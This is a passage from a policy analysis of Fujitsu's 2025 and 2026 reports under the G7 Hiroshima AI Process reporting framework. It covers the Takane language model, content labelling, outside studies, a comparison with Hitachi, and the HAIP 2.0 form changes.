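The tool also has a more basic limitation. According to its terms of use, Fujitsu designed it for tabular data of up to 30 megabytes. That suits loan screening or recruitment, but not a chatbot that stereotypes people in its replies. Fujitsu's *Toward AI safety and its trustworthy materialization AI Ethics Research* describes another tool for this, LLM Bias Diagnosis. The 2025 report doesn't name that tool, although the G7 wrote the Code largely in response to generative AI. Readers of the report would therefore learn how Fujitsu addresses bias in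 an older kind of AI, but almost nothing about bias in language models.

### Takane

The report also leaves out Takane, Fujitsu's own LLM, though it repeatedly mentions Kozuchi, through which Fujitsu offers Takane. Fujitsu launched Takane on 30 September 2024 for organisations that want to run a model in a private environment because they handle sensitive data (Fujitsu, 2024). Takane is based on Cohere's Command R+, with further training in Japanese, and only Fujitsu sells it. Fujitsu also made "a significant investment" in Cohere's $500 million funding round in July 2024, according to BetaKit's *Fujitsu launches Cohere-powered Japanese LLM for enterprise use*.

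At the launch, Fujitsu published detailed results for Takane's performance in Japanese. Takane averaged 0.92 on a standard set of language tests, against 0.84 for Command R+ and 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fujitsu and Cohere ran these tests themselves and corrected some of the reference answers. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page, Fujitsu's *Takane*, includes any results for safety, bias or resistance to attack. Fujitsu's page about techniques for shrinking Takane lists a model card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Model cards usually cover a model's uses and limits.

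Fujitsu was free to report at company level, but its language model Takane was the obvious example for several of its answers. Fujitsu was selling Takane and had a scanner that can test language models, so it could have reported what the scanner found in Takane. Cohere would have had to explain how it trained the underlying model, but Fujitsu could have described its own additional training.

Such information has become more important because of how Takane has been used since then. In a 2025 trial at a Japanese government agency, Fujitsu (2026) used it to summarise public comments on draft rules and sort them into support and opposition. Takane processed about 120,000 characters in ten minutes. It matched over 80% of the comments to the right clause of the draft law, but officials would still have to check its work.

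### Content labels and the disinformation platform

Under action 7 of the Code, the G7 asks developers to help users recognise AI-generated content. When the OECD asked whether Fujitsu uses labels, watermarks or tools for detecting where content came from, Fujitsu replied, "Currently, Fujitsu is not using these."

Fujitsu then describes its work against disinformation. In 2024 NEDO, a Japanese public body that funds industrial research, selected it for a project to develop ways of analysing false information. Fujitsu leads a group of companies and universities building what it calls the world's first platform to combine detecting disinformation with gathering and evaluating evidence. It argues that separate detectors for faked text, images, audio and video solve only part of the problem, so its platform would also collect related information from elsewhere and consider it all together.

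This may be valuable research, but it serves a different purpose from labelling. If a city used a Fujitsu system to write its public notices, a label would tell residents that AI wrote a notice, even an accurate one, while the disinformation platform would help someone find out whether a notice was false or forged, whoever wrote it. Disinformation also includes real photographs with misleading captions, to which no AI label would apply.

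Labeling AI-generated text is also easier than detecting it. A developer knows that its own system produced a text and can mark it at that moment, while someone who comes across the text later has to infer its origin and will sometimes be wrong. Labels are therefore still useful even when a good detector exists.

Fujitsu might have good reasons for not using labels. The G7 asks for them only where they are technically feasible, and short texts are hard to watermark reliably. Many of Fujitsu's business customers also know that they are using AI. But Fujitsu gives none of these reasons. To explain how people know they are dealing with an AI system, it again points to its contracts with customers, so the city's residents would depend on the city to tell them.

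### Research partnerships and standards

As part of its wider research, Fujitsu cites a fairness technology that it released as open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2023) has hosted it under the name Intersectional Fairness since 2023. In the Foundation's example, only 33.3% of young women pass an exam, a problem visible only when age and gender are examined together. Outsiders can check this technology more easily than any other work Fujitsu cites because they can read and run the code.

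Fujitsu also says it "successfully applied" to have its ethics tools included in the OECD's catalogue. That is a modest achievement, since the OECD says it does not vet or endorse the entries. The entry for AI Ethics for Fairness has no examples of anyone using the tool.

Fujitsu's links with European policy are more substantial. It helped found the AI4People forum in 2018, has contributed to four of its reports and has co-chaired its scientific committee. As a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, it also helped write the guidelines that it later turned into a checklist, the AI Ethics Impact Assessment.

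The report names the University of Oxford, the Technical University of Munich and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo as research partners. According to Fujitsu's research overview, the Munich project ran from 2022 to 2023, so it ended well before the report, while a collaboration with the University of Glasgow on AI fairness, begun in 2019, was continuing. With Ochanomizu, Fujitsu planned to apply its bias correction to AI that assesses employees, and to use interviews and workshops to judge whether the results were fair. These are a useful addition to the statistical tests because people may consider a system unfair even when its ratios look acceptable.

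Fujitsu says three of its people sit on the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Another is an editor on the international AI committee run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Fujitsu also says it contributed to standards including ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. This work fits action 10 of the Code well, but it doesn't show that Fujitsu's own products meet the standards.

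The OECD asked about research to minimise the social and environmental risks from AI, and Fujitsu responded with "social digital twins", computer models that can help with city planning, climate policy and tracking epidemics. This answer describes possible benefits of technology and doesn't address the risks from AI, such as the energy it consumes or the jobs it may displace.

Fujitsu describes its deal with AKOS, an Italian start-up, both as a contribution to standards and best practices and as research collaboration. It is at least as much a business arrangement. Fujitsu (2025) announced the deal on 18 April 2025. AKOS uses five groups of Fujitsu's tools in a service that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. One group evaluates language models for security and for bias in areas such as healthcare and education. In the announcement, a Fujitsu manager cited the company's recent pledge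 to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct as evidence of its leadership. Fujitsu published its report under the Code four days later.

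## What outside studies and the 2026 report add

Three studies of the first-round reports appeared between July 2025 and January 2026. The researchers used the reports, interviews and a survey. They did not inspect any company's AI systems, so the studies are better evidence of how companies report than of how well they manage AI.

The OECD's analysis from September 2025 summarises 20 reports, including Fujitsu's. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. Its examples include adversarial testing, which Fujitsu's LLM Vulnerability Scanner performs. But the OECD calls its findings preliminary, and it relied on descriptions it had not checked. A company may describe a method but use it rarely or badly.

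In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed the people who wrote the reports at 11 of the 19 organisations that had reported by then, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American. All 11 appear as large enterprises in the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled, so the interviews did not cover the smallest organisations that reported. On 3 June, Ema and colleagues discussed the results in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, Japanese officials and academics. Fujitsu took part, but the interviewees spoke as individuals and anonymously, so readers cannot tell which remarks, if any, came from its representative.

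For the Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and held further interviews. They also sought out policymakers, civil society groups and organisations that had chosen not to report. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, and about half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The survey is therefore a good guide to what informed readers want from the reports, but not to how many customers or members of the public want the same.

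### How far the Brookings findings fit Fujitsu

Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications operators and IT services firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and engaged little with problems specific to AI, such as the dangers of the most advanced models. Much of Fujitsu's report matches this description. Fujitsu treats AI risks as quality issues, and in two consecutive answers about security it uses the phrase "information systems, including AI systems" six times. It also does not discuss the most extreme dangers listed in the Code.

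The description fits the rest of the report less well. Fujitsu has two checks designed for AI, tells project teams to analyse attacks that could expose training data, and names a tool for testing language models. This is closer to what Bogen and colleagues found among enterprise technology companies, which described automated testing and extensive work on standards. Fujitsu seems to fall between the two groups because it is a services company with a large research operation. Its researchers built the specialised tools, but the report gives little information about how often the services business uses them.

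Bogen and colleagues also found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify, as Fujitsu's certainly are. When the OECD asked whether and how companies use independent experts to assess risks, Fujitsu said it uses the knowledge of experts "such as AISI", presumably Japan's AI Safety Institute. Fujitsu doesn't say whether the institute has examined any of its systems. It could have given the same answer whether it had commissioned an outside test or only read the institute's published guidance.

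Fujitsu includes more than 30 links, mostly to add detail to its answers. Bogen and colleagues warn that such links make it hard to follow changes over time, because companies update the pages behind them. For example, the 2025 report links to Fujitsu's AI governance page, which Fujitsu revised in 2026.

Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between measures they were using and measures they were planning or trying out. In Fujitsu's report, readers often have only the verbs to tell them which is which. The company had "deployed" its two AI checks in Japan but "is incorporating" AI risk assessments into its worldwide quality process. The report describes the vulnerability scanner in the present tense, as a tool that allows continuous monitoring before and after release. A reader could easily assume the scanner was already an established part of Fujitsu's projects, when it was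 still awaiting field trials with customers.

Bogen and colleagues suggest seven points that a good answer about risk might cover. The points make a useful checklist, but they came out nine months after Fujitsu reported, so it would be unfair to treat them as rules that Fujitsu broke.

| What a good answer might cover | What Fujitsu reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| How the company prioritises risks | It concentrates on bias and vulnerabilities, but gives no method for choosing them |
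| Which harms it addresses, both everyday and extreme | Mainly everyday harms, such as discrimination and data leaks |
| Whether safety teams are independent of product teams | Nothing |
| Who decides in high-risk cases, and how staff escalate them | An escalation mechanism exists, but Fujitsu doesn't say who decides |
| When checks take place, and who is responsible | Checks begin while Fujitsu is negotiating a deal, but it names few of the people responsible |
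| Oversight by the board | The board hears about the ethics committee's discussions |
| Measures beyond legal requirements | Fujitsu describes voluntary checks but doesn't compare them with the law |

Some of these gaps are failures of reporting rather than of practice, as Fujitsu's fuller answers to METI in 2023 about suspending projects suggest.

### Why companies answered as they did

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that the purpose of some questions was unclear and that they didn't know how much detail to give. Bogen and colleagues partly support them, pointing out that many of the questions ask whether an organisation does something without asking what it does, and that companies tended to reply that they had a policy. This may explain some of Fujitsu's vaguer answers, such as the one on privacy policies, but not its silence on incentives for disclosing risks,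 which the OECD asked about plainly.

Several Japanese companies also told Ema and colleagues that coordinating the report with the relevant departments was a significant challenge. Such difficulties could explain why Fujitsu's report describes the same checks as worldwide in one answer and Japanese in another, though there may be another reason. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a follow-up guide to the Tokyo study, includes a worksheet that staff can circulate among departments and a chapter on who reads the reports.

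Fujitsu's frequent references to its contracts are understandable, because business suppliers are more used to informing clients than the public. But Ema and colleagues also found that reports written for business clients were typically more technical, with details that could help a client choose a supplier. Fujitsu's report has few such details. A bank comparing suppliers would learn that Fujitsu is willing to discuss a model's accuracy and vulnerabilities, but not how accurate or vulnerable any of its models are. Ema and colleagues propose that each company state its intended audience at the start, which would at least make it easier to judge whether the report serves that audience.

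At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for scoring the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from reporting at all. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. For instance, if a ranking rewarded the number of tests a company mentioned, companies might mention more tests without doing them any better.

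These are serious objections, but they come from companies that a ranking could embarrass. Bogen and colleagues write that if readers can't tell strong practices from weak ones, a company with strong practices gains little by reporting. They add that companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps. It should be possible to compare particular answers without giving each company a score, and Fujitsu's answers can be compared this way with those in Hitachi's report.

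### Hitachi's answers to the same questions

Like Fujitsu, Hitachi is a large Japanese company that sells mainly to businesses and government agencies. Its report is 18 pages long, one more than Fujitsu's, but Hitachi had the advantage of reporting in November 2025, when 22 other reports were already online.

Hitachi gives a clearer definition of risk. It lists seven matters that its staff must address throughout a project, including safety, privacy, fairness and security, and defines risks in relation to them. Hitachi classifies a risk as high if it affects human life or fundamental human rights, or influences people's emotions and thoughts. A specialised committee assesses all high-risk projects.

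Under these rules, Hitachi would probably send the hypothetical hiring tool for the retailer in Osaka to its committee, because discrimination in hiring affects a fundamental right. Fujitsu's answer contains only two areas of concern and a reference to a research tool, so an outsider couldn't make a similar guess about Fujitsu. Hitachi's rule, however, would make many ordinary systems high-risk if read literally, because advertisements, news recommendations and chatbots all influence people's thoughts. Neither company explains when a risk becomes "unreasonable".

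Fujitsu answers the question about content labelling more directly than Hitachi. Fujitsu admits that it uses no labels, while Hitachi never says whether it does. Hitachi says that its contracts and specifications explain the use of AI, and that it is researching watermarks for AI-generated text. Its answer about copyright also mentions employee guidelines that recommend clearly marking the output of generative AI. Hitachi may therefore have been doing more labelling than Fujitsu, although this isn't clear from their answers about labelling.

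Hitachi also says it doesn't have outsiders assess an LLM because it doesn't develop or provide one of its own. Fujitsu couldn't have given that reason, since it was already selling Takane.

### What HAIP 2.0 changed

The OECD addressed several of these problems in HAIP 2.0, the version of the reporting framework it launched on 28 May 2026. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and the OECD marks which questions it recommends for each role. The framework has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, though many have several parts. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes tick-boxes with many of the open questions, and its new questions are more specific on subjects where Fujitsu's first report gave little detail.

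| Subject | Original version | HAIP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme dangers | An open question about defining and classifying risks | A tick-box for capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, with weapons and cyberattacks as examples, and a question about when severe risks become unreasonable |
| Decisions to release a system | An open question about testing | Who has authority to decide, what evidence they need and who must approve |
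| Metrics | Part of a question with several parts | A field for tools and metrics after most questions |
| Content labels | An open question | Yes, no or not applicable, followed by details of the labels and standards |
| AI agents | No question | Whether the organisation develops or uses them, and which controls it applies |

AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. New questions about them have produced figures that were not available from the first round. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, and one of those eight has fewer than ten employees. Fujitsu is among the 31, but the totals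 don't show whether it is among the 26.

Tick-boxes make it easier to count practices than to judge them. A company can tick "Internal red teaming" whether it tested for an afternoon or for months. The metrics field is for the names of metrics, not their results, so a company could name a vulnerability scanner and leave out how many attacks succeeded. The OECD still doesn't verify the answers, and companies still don't have to name their models.

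The labelling question has also become less informative about companies that use no labels. Such a company, as Fujitsu said it was in 2025, can just tick "No", because all the follow-up questions are for companies that answered "Yes". It could describe research on disinformation under a later heading, but the OECD doesn't ask why it has no labels. The most important omission from Fujitsu's first answer was its reason for not using them.

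More structure doesn't seem to have put companies off. The 31 reports submitted in those four months exceed the 25 published in all of 2025, and about half came from organisations that had not reported before. These figures aren't a fair test of how companies would respond to a ranking, because the OECD had also simplified the form and announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations, including Fujitsu and Cohere, had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). But they suggest that companies will accept easier comparison if nobody uses it to rank them.

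### The second filing

The OECD lists Fujitsu's second report with a reporting period of Q3 2026 and a publication date of 2 October 2026, the same date as thirty other reports. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations submitted these reports between June and September, so the gap of more than 17 months between Fujitsu's two publication dates somewhat exaggerates its delay. Even a June submission would have missed the 12-month deadline, which passed in April, but the OECD had not yet launched the new form by then.

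The first report from Cohere, whose model underlies Takane, appeared on the same day, also for Q3 2026. The OECD plans to publish an analysis of the new reports it receives by 15 January 2027.
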